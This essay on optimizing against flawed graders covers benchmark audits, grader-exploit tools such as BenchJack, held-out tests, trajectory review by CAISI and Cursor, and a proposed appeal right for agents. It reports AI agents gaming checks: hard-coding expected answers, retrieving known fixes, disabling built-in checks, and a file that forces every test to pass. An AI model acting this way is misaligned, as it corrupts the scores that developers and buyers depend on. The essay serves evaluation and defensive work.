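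OpenAI may have had legal reasons to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that same week. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), instead says "should have", which comes close to admitting that somebody had a duty.

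OpenAI plans to assign some of the missing duties by specifying which teams must join the response to an incident, who can pause or end a run, and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on June 27 and the alert had been rated that severe, responders would have had to justify the conclusion that "stopping isn't required."

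These rules cover the response to an incident but not the tasks that helped cause it. OpenAI says it is training models to report broken tasks or stop safely, which should help, but a model's report still needs to reach a person whose job is to fix the task. The changes after the sycophancy episode were similarly limited, because they gave testers more influence over launches, and the model that drove the July incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to launch.

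### Why better-led teams may report more errors

All of these organizations depended on somebody speaking up. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams work, examined errors in giving drugs to patients in eight units at two hospitals. Units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly tended to have higher rates of detected errors, although one would expect better-led units to make fewer errors.

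Her explanation was that the nurses in these units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A researcher who didn't know the error rates observed the units, interviewed staff, and found large differences in how openly people discussed errors. In some units, nurses expected blame and kept quiet.

A count of reported errors can be misleading. For example, if one unit makes 20 errors and reports 15, while another makes 30 and reports 5, the safer unit appears three times worse. If a manager then punishes the safer unit, it will probably report fewer errors the next year, and the manager may mistake the drop for an improvement.

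The study is a reason for caution but not proof, because it covered only eight units and nobody knew how many errors each one really made. Some of the units with high counts may have made more errors, perhaps because they had sicker patients. Also, a nurse who gives the wrong dose can often recognize the mistake, while an engineer looking at a strange molecule may have no mistake of their own to report.

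Still, the orbiter investigators noticed similar "defensive mechanisms" after the loss among the people working on NASA's next Mars mission, a lander that was already on its way. Staff were communicating less and failing to raise concerns.

The same caution applies to comparisons between AI developers. The share of training environments that Anthropic flagged in its 2026 audit doesn't show that its graders are worse than those of a developer that has published no figure. Buyers who treat such a figure as a sign of worse graders give sellers a reason not to look for problems.

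Openness is also a limited remedy. OpenAI's testers spoke up in 2025, and the navigators wrote emails, but each group also needed someone with authority who was willing to act on incomplete evidence.

### The incidents compared

In three of the four incidents, people inside the organization noticed something before most of the damage occurred. This is evidence that failures persist because warnings don't lead to action, but it is weaker than it seems because faults that nobody notices don't get postmortems. Sakana's fault might have gone unnoticed if the company had kept its kernels private.

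Published lessons may go unused. NASA found that many of the problems behind the orbiter's loss also contributed to the failure of its DART mission in 2005, five years after the agency received the investigators' recommendations.

| | Sakana, 2025 | Sycophancy, 2025 | Mars orbiter, 1999 | OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Evaluation code let kernels skip a check | Reward favored agreeable answers | Thrust data in the wrong units | Impossible training tasks, unsolved test tasks and weak containment |
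| Who saw signs first | Outside readers | Expert testers, vaguely | Navigators | An internal team |
| Who could stop the work | Sakana | Whoever approved the launch | Mission managers, with no tested emergency maneuver | On-call staff and incident leaders |
| How long it took | About 2 days from publication to admission | About 3 days from launch to recognition | 5 months of doubts before the loss, then 6 days to find the cause | Nearly 8 weeks from first sighting to shutdown |
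| Named owner | None for the evaluation code | None for the launch decision | None clearly in charge of the mission | None for the faulty tasks |

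## Checks before the optimizer runs

Sakana's evaluation code, the Mars orbiter's thrust files and OpenAI's impossible training tasks were all faulty before anybody relied on them. A team that looks for such faults in advance doesn't have to interpret a vague warning or argue about stopping a run. It needs more than one kind of check, because a check good at finding wrong answers may be useless against cheating.

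### A second expert who hasn't seen the answer

In blind solving, an expert who didn't write a task attempts it from the instructions the model will get, without seeing the reference answer. The expert submits an answer and notes anything they had to guess. If their answer differs from the reference answer, the expert may have made a mistake, the instructions may be unclear, or the reference answer may be wrong. The domain team should do this work, since engineers usually can't do the tasks.

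Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, shows that a lighter review can miss faulty answers. Experts reviewed the questions before release, but they could skip checking an answer if it would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). In 2025, FutureHouse, the laboratory behind ether0, audited the biology and chemistry questions using human reviewers and AI analysis. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

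The organizers' own audits found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count against an answer. Much of the gap between the organizers' and FutureHouse's figures may therefore come from how they counted disagreement. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also reports wrong or unphysical reference answers in 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions.

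Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked the entire test. They accepted 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up nearly three-quarters of the test, but not all of them had wrong answers. Some needed only a better worked explanation, and some of the uncertain ones needed a specialist the team didn't have. Where the team corrected a question or its answer, the accuracy of AI models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. Some of that gain may be circular, since the team had used models' attempts to help find and repair the errors.

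A single blind solver isn't enough to settle a dispute. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, eight chemists answered 600 multiple-choice questions before seeing the source material. Individually they averaged 73.3% correct, but as a group they agreed on the official answer for 94% of the questions. When two or three of them got a question wrong, they usually picked different wrong answers.

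That pattern suggests treating a reference answer as wrong only when two solvers independently give the same different answer. Suppose 16 of 100 reference answers are wrong and each solver is right 73.3% of the time, with independent mistakes. One solver will dispute nearly all of the 16, but also about 22 of the 84 correct ones, so most of the disputes will be false alarms. Requiring two solvers to agree will catch about 9 of the 16 and raise only one or two false alarms. The team could act on those disputes immediately and send the others to a third expert. It should also match solvers to specialties, since one of the eight chemists scored 94.1% within his own.

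The cost of these checks is mostly expert time. At $100 an hour, two solvers who each spend an hour on a $200 training task would double its price to $400. That is still much less than the roughly $2,400 of computing that Erdil and colleagues projected for such a task over its lifetime.

A team that can't check everything should probably start with the tasks that models fail. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts from other groups audited 40 selected questions after models had attempted them. Of the 20 hardest for the models, 16 needed revision or removal, compared with 5 of the other 20.

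### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI took the same approach with SWE-bench Verified, the set of coding tasks that 1a3orn used as an example of careful authors making mistakes. The tasks had already been through an expensive review in 2024, when three experts independently checked each of 1,699 candidates and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The company's o3 model had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 struggled with. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, the original review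 missed serious flaws in about one in six of the 500.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the task description didn't include. One task described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

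A reviewer who reads such a test beside the original fix can easily find it reasonable. Someone who tries to write the fix from the instructions alone will notice almost at once that the name is missing, which is a good reason to have experts solve tasks and not just read them.

These graders can cause exploits because they are too strict. If honest work gets no credit, a model can get credit only by some other route. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. A model trained on this task would learn that it can get credit by remembering the answer.

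### Attacking the grader on purpose

Blind solving rarely reveals a grader that is too lenient, because an honest expert doesn't submit bad answers to see whether they pass. Someone else has to do that, and the optimizing team is usually the better choice because it knows how models exploit graders.

The quickest way to attack a grader takes an afternoon. An engineer submits an empty answer, a random one, a good one multiplied by 50, and one at the edge of what the rules allow. The domain team says beforehand what each should score, and any other result is a fault to investigate. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes how GenProg, an early program-repair system, had to sort a list and returned an empty one, because the checker tested only whether the output was in order. Submitting an empty answer would have exposed this flaw in a minute, and submitting a rescaled one would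 have exposed the main flaw in the Virtual Cell Challenge.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that automates a much more thorough attack. BenchJack directs an AI coding agent to audit a benchmark, the set of tasks and graders used to test a model. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles anything the model can change. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers left where the model can read them, or a grader that accepts test results the model could have altered. Finally, it writes a program designed to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks.

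The program must go through the benchmark's official procedure, using only the information and actions available to a model during a normal run. If it then scores 100%, that shows the flaw is real.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks for coding, web browsing and other computer work. It reported 219 distinct flaws and produced a working exploit for each benchmark, with near-perfect scores on nine. On SWE-bench Verified, the exploit was a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every test's reported result to a pass.

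Three experts per task could not have caught this by reviewing the tasks, because the fault was in the machinery that ran them all. Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Blind solving is a good way to find the first sort, but a single flaw of the second sort can make all that careful reviewing irrelevant. (Wang and colleagues misdescribe OpenAI's audit as finding tests that incorrect solutions could pass. It found tests that correct solutions could fail, so the two studies complement each other better than their paper suggests.)

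### What happened after the repairs

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again, only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified was among the benchmarks that remained highly exploitable.

How well repair worked depended on the benchmark's original design. Some benchmarks ran the model and the grader in the same environment, so whenever the repair agent blocked one way of interfering with the grader, BenchJack could find another. The teams that built them would have to separate the two. The four benchmarks that responded well to repair already had better separation and handled the model's output more strictly. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and on two of them BenchJack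 could no longer exploit any.

A seller who shows that a known exploit no longer works has shown little, so the buyer should ask for a new attack after every repair. Sellers can run one without learning which model the buyer will train, so secrecy is a poor reason to skip it. BenchJack needs little human supervision, and Wang and colleagues released a version that runs as a single command inside ordinary coding agents. They also wrote a list of 30 yes-or-no questions for checking by hand.

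The results are strong evidence that these ten graders were easy to fool, but weaker evidence about how often models fool them. BenchJack can study the grader's code before it attacks, while a model in training may never come across the same flaw. An exploit rate of zero could understate the risk, since it shows only that one attacker found no exploit. The attacker and the repairer were also both built on Anthropic's Claude Code and may have missed the same flaws.

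All ten benchmarks also involve work on a computer. A fusion simulator may have no files to tamper with and still contain a region where its physics is wrong. A small trial search is more useful in that case. The engineers run the optimizer briefly, and the domain team examines the highest-scoring results.

### Two scores instead of one

If a score has a gap, a project can add a second score that doesn't share it. The domain team usually writes the second score, but the optimizing team often decides how to combine the two. That decision can matter as much as the score.

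Suppose the drug company's chemists train a second solubility predictor, just as accurate as the first, and the engineers rank molecules by the average of the two. If ρ is the correlation between the predictors' errors, averaging reduces the variance of the error from 1 to (1 + ρ)/2. If the errors are uncorrelated, the top-scoring of a million molecules would fall short of its score by 2.0 units, down from 3.4 with one predictor. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both predictors learned from the same measurements, the shortfall is still 3.2, so the second predictor barely helps.

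The unusual ring makes the first predictor overrate one molecule in 10,000 by eight units. With that predictor alone, these molecules took about 90 of the top 100 places. If the second predictor scores them correctly, the average of the two scores is still four units too high, and they keep about 30 places. If the engineers instead rank each molecule by the lower of its two scores, almost none of them make the top 100.

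A second score closes an exploit if a solution has to do well on both scores. If a large gain on one can offset a loss on the other, the optimizer may exploit whichever is easier. A badly chosen rule can also cancel the loss entirely, as Arc's cap did.

Each added score is another program with its own faults, and somebody has to try to exploit them before the search. With more scores, the optimizer may also find fewer good answers, as it did when Guo and Schwaller expanded their score.

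The evidence for this practice is mostly arithmetic like this and a few project histories. There is more evidence for attacking the grader. I would be surprised if the practice were wrong for independent scores, but scores with different names may not be independent.

### Tasks with more than one right answer

Gabor and colleagues provide the clearest numbers on what happens when a grader's standard for a correct answer differs from the task's. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and a folder containing the tests, which made cheating easy. For example, an agent could hard-code the expected answers, writing them into the program instead of solving the problem.

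Nine of the problems were ambiguous. Either the grader accepted only one of several valid answers, or some tests contradicted the instructions. In one problem, any pair of whole numbers that met a condition was a valid answer. In the simplest case, every pair ending in 1 was correct, but the grader accepted only (20250126, 1).

| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems |
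|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 2.1% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.2% | 0% |

In total, the agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous problems and 4 of 435 attempts at clear ones. The gap is very large, but only nine of the problems were ambiguous. Gabor and colleagues identified two of those nine as ambiguous while reviewing the agents' work, so cheating may have helped draw attention to them.

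Part of the result is almost inevitable, because nobody could guess 20250126 without looking at the tests. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coding can be reasonable when the rest of the program is correct. For a company that trains on such problems, though, the reason for hard-coding hardly matters. The grader rewards copying the expected answer and gives no reward for a valid one, so the optimizer reinforces copying.

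This is a good reason for the two teams to settle requirements together before the search. Each team can write down a few answers it would accept and a few it would reject, then run them all through the grader. The domain team knows which answers are valid, and the engineers know which ones an optimizer is likely to try. The experiment didn't test meetings between teams, so it is more direct evidence for removing ambiguity than for any particular way of doing it.

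### The solubility project, in order

At the drug company, both teams and the head of compound selection would first spend an hour reviewing the requirement. "Dissolves well in water" doesn't specify the acidity, and many compounds dissolve much better in the acidic stomach than in neutral water. If the chemists measured solubility under one condition and the project needs the other, it is better to find out before anyone ranks a million molecules.

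The chemists would then run the closest equivalent to blind solving, in which a colleague who didn't build the predictor remeasures 20 compounds without seeing the recorded values. The 20 should include the compounds with the largest prediction errors, since a large disagreement sometimes means that the record is wrong. This would catch swapped samples and mistaken units. It takes some laboratory time but no new synthesis if the compounds are still in stock.

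Next, the engineers try to break the predictor. They submit an empty structure, random text, an enormous molecule, and a single molecule written in two ways. If the predictor returns 99 for anything it can't read, they will know within minutes, and the chemists can fix it the same day. The engineers then repeat the tests on the repaired version.

The next check is a trial search of 50,000 molecules drawn at random from the library. About five of them should have the misread ring, and those five will probably take about half of the top ten places. The engineers may see nothing odd in the list, so they pass it to a chemist, who has a good chance of noticing that the same ring keeps appearing. The chemists' original test would probably have missed the problem.

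If the budget allows, the chemists would also train a second predictor on measurements from a different source, and the engineers would rank by the lower of the two scores. The head of compound selection decides whether the second predictor is worth the expense and whether the remaining faults are small enough to start the full search.

These checks reduce the optimizer's curse but don't eliminate it. Even with two predictors whose errors are unrelated, a typical compound in the top 100 would be eight or nine times less soluble than the lower of its two predicted values. With one predictor, it was about 90 times less soluble than predicted, so the checks would have been well worth doing, but the company should still make 10 of the compounds before it pays for the rest.

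## Checks while the optimizer runs and after it stops

Those 10 compounds would be a *held-out check*, a test that the optimizer never sees and can't optimize against. A team can run one before the search ends. It can also examine how the optimizer earns its scores, score the results with a second domain model, and give people and AI agents a way to report a faulty task. These practices can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but some stop working once the optimizer responds to them.

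### Gains that vanish in real use

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a Weco AI paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, measured how often a rising score doesn't reflect a real improvement. The researchers gave coding agents 43 kernels to speed up. After each attempt, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers also measured how fast a complete model trained with the finished kernel, but never showed the agent that result. They also used ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems. There, the agent saw its results on a few test cases, and the researchers kept the full set of cases hidden.

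Three language models worked on every task for 100 steps, with three runs for each of five versions of the search. In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs, the visible score improved but the hidden score didn't.

The gap between the two scores grew as the search went on. The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. A team that runs its held-out check only once, early in the search, could therefore be badly misled about the final result.

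The workshop paper calls all these cases reward hacking, which is too broad if the term suggests cheating. *LLM4LLM* (2026), a paper on the same kind of work, describes more innocent reasons why a kernel can pass its own tests and then fail inside a model. One kernel read memory outside its own area, which was harmless in a fresh test but caused a failure in the full model. Another sped up the stage in which a language model reads a prompt, but didn't apply to the stage in which it writes the answer. The people who ran the search are less to blame for these failures than for cheating, although the buyer of the kernel gets nothing in either case.

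*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) followed up the workshop paper with 30 larger programming tasks. The visible tests checked each feature of a program separately, and the hidden tests used the features together. Almost every agent did very well on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely.

An agent was asked to write a compiler, which turns C code into a program a computer can run. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because its visible score was higher. Running the hidden tests on both would have shown that the real compiler was better.

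A team that uses its held-out check to choose a result needs a fresh check to learn how good that result is. If ten results are equally good and the held-out check measures each with a random error of one unit, the result with the highest score will on average look 1.54 units better than it is, by the same arithmetic that inflates the best of ten estimates.

Making the hidden tests visible isn't a reliable fix either. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents extra tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

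The domain team should usually write the held-out check, because writing it requires knowing what the visible score leaves out. Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It had passed a standard collection of over 900 test programs but passed only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Nearly all the difference came from faulty programs that a compiler should reject, because the standard collection checked only whether correct programs ran correctly.

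More optimization doesn't always bring more exploits. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that improved by rewriting the software around them. On 38 held-out kernel cases, later agents used exploits less often than earlier ones, although the grade used to select them had never measured exploit use. The paper can't identify which rewrites reduced it, so developers can't copy them, but the result is a good reason to measure the trend in exploit use in each project.

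### Hidden tests, model judges and changed files

Held-out tests are less reliable at detecting exploits than their simplicity suggests. In EvilGenie, an experiment with clear and ambiguous programming problems, Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were exploits, and three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Each of those four failed only one held-out test, so a program that fails several warrants more suspicion.

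The hidden tests also missed some bad programs. On the clear problems, three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every visible and hidden test without solving the problem in general.

Gabor and colleagues also ran an automated check for changes to the test files, and it flagged six submissions. In five of them, Google's agent had deleted the files after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had altered the testing program, but its answer was correct anyway. The check caught no wrong answers, but it takes so little effort that a team might as well have one.

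A language model that read the problem and the finished program did best. On clear problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed none of the known exploits. On ambiguous problems, it raised two false alarms and missed two exploits, both involving incorrect test cases, which it couldn't see.

These figures come from only 12 known exploits among 308 programs. People reviewed the suspicious programs and spot-checked some of the others, so they could have missed an exploit that fooled every detector. Short contest programs are also easy to judge. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 collection of 517 trajectories, covering 54 kinds of exploit, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63%.

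### Reading how an agent got its score

Someone has to read the agent's trajectory to find out whether it looked up the answer, because a judge can't detect this from the finished program alone. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, searched its old evaluation records for cheating and published the results in 2025.

CAISI had far too many trajectories for people to read, so it used three language models to review each one. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the process. The models received the agent's score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each model rated its confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted an average of 5 or more as a detection. People then checked every successful case of cheating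 that CAISI reported.

On 40 security puzzles in which an agent must find a secret string, GPT-5 found the answer online three times and o3 did so once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a later version of the software it was supposed to fix. On five tasks, o4-mini passed the tests with code that wouldn't have worked as a real repair. In one of them, it disabled a built-in check instead of fixing the bug that set it off.

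In a third benchmark, the agent had to attack a server through one particular flaw. GPT-4o instead sent random data until the server stopped responding. The grader gave credit because it checked only whether the server was down.

Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. All 14 models CAISI examined tried to guess a secret string at least once, and none guessed correctly. An optimizing team should care about failed attempts because training against a slightly weaker grader could reinforce the same behavior.

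Newer models have cheated much more often where the environment made it easy. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. A model read 731 trajectories in which Anthropic's Opus 4.8 attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful trajectories, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix from the web or the project's history instead of working it out.

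Hidden tests would have missed this, since the retrieved fix was correct. When Cursor removed the project histories and blocked most internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could evidently solve many of these tasks without looking up the answer. Cursor has a reason to criticize Anthropic's model because it sells a competing one, Composer 2.5, but Composer's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

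### What a chemist would notice

A team that reads a random sample will find common faults quickly. If 5% of trajectories contain a failure, which is Auriel W's limit for an acceptable environment, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. Reading 50 trajectories takes one person about a day at her speed. If the failure rate is 0.5%, the chance drops to 22%. The team should therefore also read the trajectories behind any sudden jump in the score, because a newly discovered exploit often causes such a jump.

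Whoever reads the trajectory must also be able to recognize the fault. Suppose the drug company replaces its library with a program that invents molecules, and the program learns to attach a permanently charged group to every molecule. An engineer would see valid edits and rising solubility, but a chemist would know that charged molecules tend to dissolve well and have trouble crossing the wall of the gut. The company wanted soluble compounds because the body absorbs them more easily, so the program would be raising the score without making the molecules easier to absorb.

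CAISI, Gabor and colleagues, and Jain didn't compare domain experts with engineers as readers, so their work can't show how many more faults an expert would find. The closest evidence is in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, where the reviewing models often wrongly flagged legitimate solutions to the security puzzles as cheating, but became much more reliable once CAISI gave them write-ups of the intended solutions.

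CAISI doesn't report the size of the improvement, and a write-up is a poor substitute for a chemist. An open-ended chemistry task may not even have an intended solution to write up. Still, whoever reads the trajectories seems to need to know what honest work looks like. The domain team could explain that in a page of notes, even if it has no time to read trajectories itself.

Asking an agent to examine its own score jumps is less promising. In one version of the ICLR experiment, whenever the visible score set a new record, the researchers showed the agent its history and asked whether it was exploiting the test. The share of worthless gains on kernels fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on ALE-Bench it rose from 44.1% to 64.8%. When the researchers triggered self-reviews at random instead, the reviews helped on kernels at a probability of 15% per step but not at 10% or 20%, so luck may explain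 part of the result.

The agent had no new test to run during these reviews, and the visible score still determined which version won. A person who investigates a jump in the score can run a held-out check and stop the search, so the experiment is weak evidence about human reviews.

### Five opinions about a wind farm

A second domain model is cheaper than a laboratory test and can show whether the simulator or the optimization went wrong. Wind Task 37, a research collaboration under the International Energy Agency, ran an exercise that shows this clearly. Each wind turbine slows the air for the turbines behind it, and a *wake model* predicts by how much.

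In *Best Practices for Wake Model and Optimization Algorithm Selection* (Baker, Stanley and colleagues, 2019), five participants each chose a wake model and an optimizer, then arranged nine turbines to produce as much energy as possible. Each participant then used their wake model to score all five layouts.

The organizers expected each participant to rank their own layout first, but only two did. The other three wake models also ranked those two layouts highest, which were nearly identical. Readers can also use the published scores to calculate how much less energy each of the three losing layouts would produce than the best of the five.

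| Layout | Shortfall under its own wake model | Shortfall under the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 0.6% | 2.1% to 4.1% |
| Participant 2 | 5.6% | 1.9% to 7.1% |
| Participant 3 | 0.6% | 0.7% to 1.1% |

Checking with a second model should catch layouts like Participant 1's. That layout was almost the best under the model it was optimized against and clearly worse under all the others, so it may have depended on a quirk of that model.

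Participant 2's problem was instead that its optimizer had missed a much better layout. Its own wake model predicted 6% more energy from a competitor's layout than from the one the optimizer found. If the team had looked only at the low scores from other models, it might have blamed the people who wrote the wake model. Teams arguing about blame could run the same test by scoring someone else's solution with their own domain model.

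Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models are similar. The two winning participants used variants of the same wake model, and a third used a model from the same family. In their abstract, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether the winners had a better optimizer or a wake model that was easier to optimize. They planned to check the layouts with a much more detailed airflow simulation, which would have been a better held-out check.

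Separate authors can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities work independently from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defense problem. Knight and Leveson then ran a million tests on each version.

Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places. Two solubility predictors could likewise both fail on a molecule with an unusual ring, even if the people who built them worked separately. Basing a second predictor on new measurements probably matters more than having someone else build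 it.

A team can also include the disagreement between models in the score. *Wind Farm Layout Optimization Accounting for Uncertainty in Model Selection* (O'Neill, Réthoré and colleagues, 2025) searched for layouts that lost little energy to wakes and on which several wake models agreed. In the best case, uncertainty fell by 0.26% in exchange for a 0.13% increase in losses. The added loss is small, but the optimizer now responds to all of those models, so none of them can serve as a held-out check on the result. The team should keep another model in reserve for that check.

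### Ten compounds at a time

*LLM4LLM* recommends testing candidate kernels in the full model during the search, before accepting them. A computer can run that test many times a day. The drug company's laboratory can make only a few compounds at a time, so the company must decide when to test, how many to make and which ones.

The teams can schedule checks by the number of molecules ranked. Suppose the engineers pause after ranking 10,000 molecules, again after 100,000, and finally after the full million. At each pause, ordinary prediction error makes the true solubility of the top 100 fall further below their scores, by an amount that the teams can calculate in advance. The table assumes, as before, that true solubility varies as much as the predictor's errors. The last column adds the effect of the ring, which occurs in one molecule out of 10,000 and makes the predictor overrate that molecule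 by eight units, or 5.6 log units.

| Molecules ranked | Average shortfall of the top 100, in log units | With the misread ring |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

If the measured shortfall stays close to the middle column, it is the ordinary optimizer's curse, and the company can adjust the scores. If the shortfall grows much faster than that column, the predictor has some other fault, and the engineers should stop.

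Four compounds would be enough to detect the ordinary shortfall. With individual errors of about 0.7 log units, their average would be uncertain by 0.35, much less than any figure in the table. Making more would help catch a fault that affects only part of the list. After 100,000 molecules, about 10 of the top 100 would contain the ring. Four compounds picked at random from those 100 would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one with the ring, and ten would have about a two-in-three chance.

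The average alone might not reveal the fault at that stage, because 2.1 is too close to 1.7. But a chemist who looked at the individual results would see that one compound was several hundred thousand times less soluble than predicted. The company would probably want an explanation before it continued.

The laboratory should choose these ten at random from the current top 100. If the chemists pick the ones they like, the results will probably make the list look better than it is. The laboratory can add a few random molecules from the whole library for comparison. The chemists may also want to measure a few molecules on which two predictors disagree, because they can learn a lot from those, but they should leave them out of the average. Once they retrain the predictor on any of these measurements, they need new compounds for the next check.

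This plan is based on calculations for an invented company. A real laboratory that needs six weeks per batch might sensibly skip the first pause and make a larger batch at the second.

### A right to say that the task is broken

Agents sometimes detect a fault before anyone else does, as when OpenAI's agents received tasks with files they couldn't open. A 2026 proposal would give agents a right of appeal.

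An agent could pause at any point and appeal, claiming that the task is impossible or ambiguous, or that the grader is wrong. It would have to attach checkable evidence, such as the name of a missing file, or ask a precise question whose answer would settle the matter. A separate program would accept the appeal, reject it or pass it to a more capable program, with a person as the last resort. If the appeal succeeded, the developer could discard the attempt instead of marking it as a failure.

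The agent would also state the probability that its appeal would succeed. The proposal scores this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 for a successful appeal and 0 for a rejected one. A lower score is better. If an appeal really has a 30% chance, an agent that says 30% gets an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it says 90%, the average penalty rises to 0.57. The agent therefore does best by giving its honest estimate.

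An agent could avoid every penalty by never appealing. To prevent this, the developer would sometimes interrupt an agent and ask how likely an appeal would be to succeed. If the agent gave a high estimate but hadn't appealed, that would count against it. The developer would also plant some tasks it knew to be impossible.

The proposal is openly speculative and comes with no experiment. Its scoring rule would give a perfect score to an agent that files a hopeless appeal and predicts a 0% chance of success, even though the appeal wastes everyone's time. Agents might also learn to recognize the planted tasks and appeal only on those. The program that judges the appeals is itself a grader, so an optimizer could find exploits in it.

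Staff need the same right, but they can use a much simpler process. A chemist who distrusts a list could send the owner one paragraph with the evidence and a rough probability that the list is bad, and the owner would have to answer by the next day. Giving a probability protects the chemist if the warning turns out to be wrong. With the costs assumed earlier, a 10% chance of a bad list is enough to justify a week's delay, so nine out of ten such warnings could be false alarms and the chemist would still be doing the job well. But a company shouldn't include Brier scores in performance reviews, because people who expect a penalty for a wrong guess may stop reporting.

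### The order of the evidence, and who can stop a run

From the strongest evidence to the weakest, the practices rank roughly as follows:

1. **Held-out checks that resemble real use.** They exposed worthless gains in a large share of the Weco AI runs. An attack on the grader beforehand, of the kind BenchJack automates, is a good complement but can't replace them.
2. **Reading trajectories, with models to sort them and people to confirm.** CAISI and Cursor both found cheating that the scores had hidden, but neither knows how much it missed.
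3. **Real experiments during the search.** They are the strictest held-out check, but the case for any particular number or schedule is still mostly arithmetic.
4. **A second domain model.** The wind exercise had only five layouts, and Knight and Leveson give a good reason to distrust agreement.
5. **Self-review by the agent.** It helped with one kind of task and was followed by worse results on another.
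6. **Appeals by agents.** The idea is sensible, but there are no results yet.

A project with little money should start with a small held-out check and a day of reading. Neither will help if the search continues regardless of the results, as OpenAI's tests did after the early warnings in 2026.

The owner of the combined system must be free to stop a run, but may be asleep when an alert arrives. The engineer on duty should be able to pause the run without asking anyone, and should have practiced doing it. The lead chemist should also be able to order a pause, which the engineer should carry out before discussing it. Only the owner should approve a restart, after hearing from both teams. Of the three, a company is most likely to forget the chemist, because chemists don't usually have an account on the computers that run the search.
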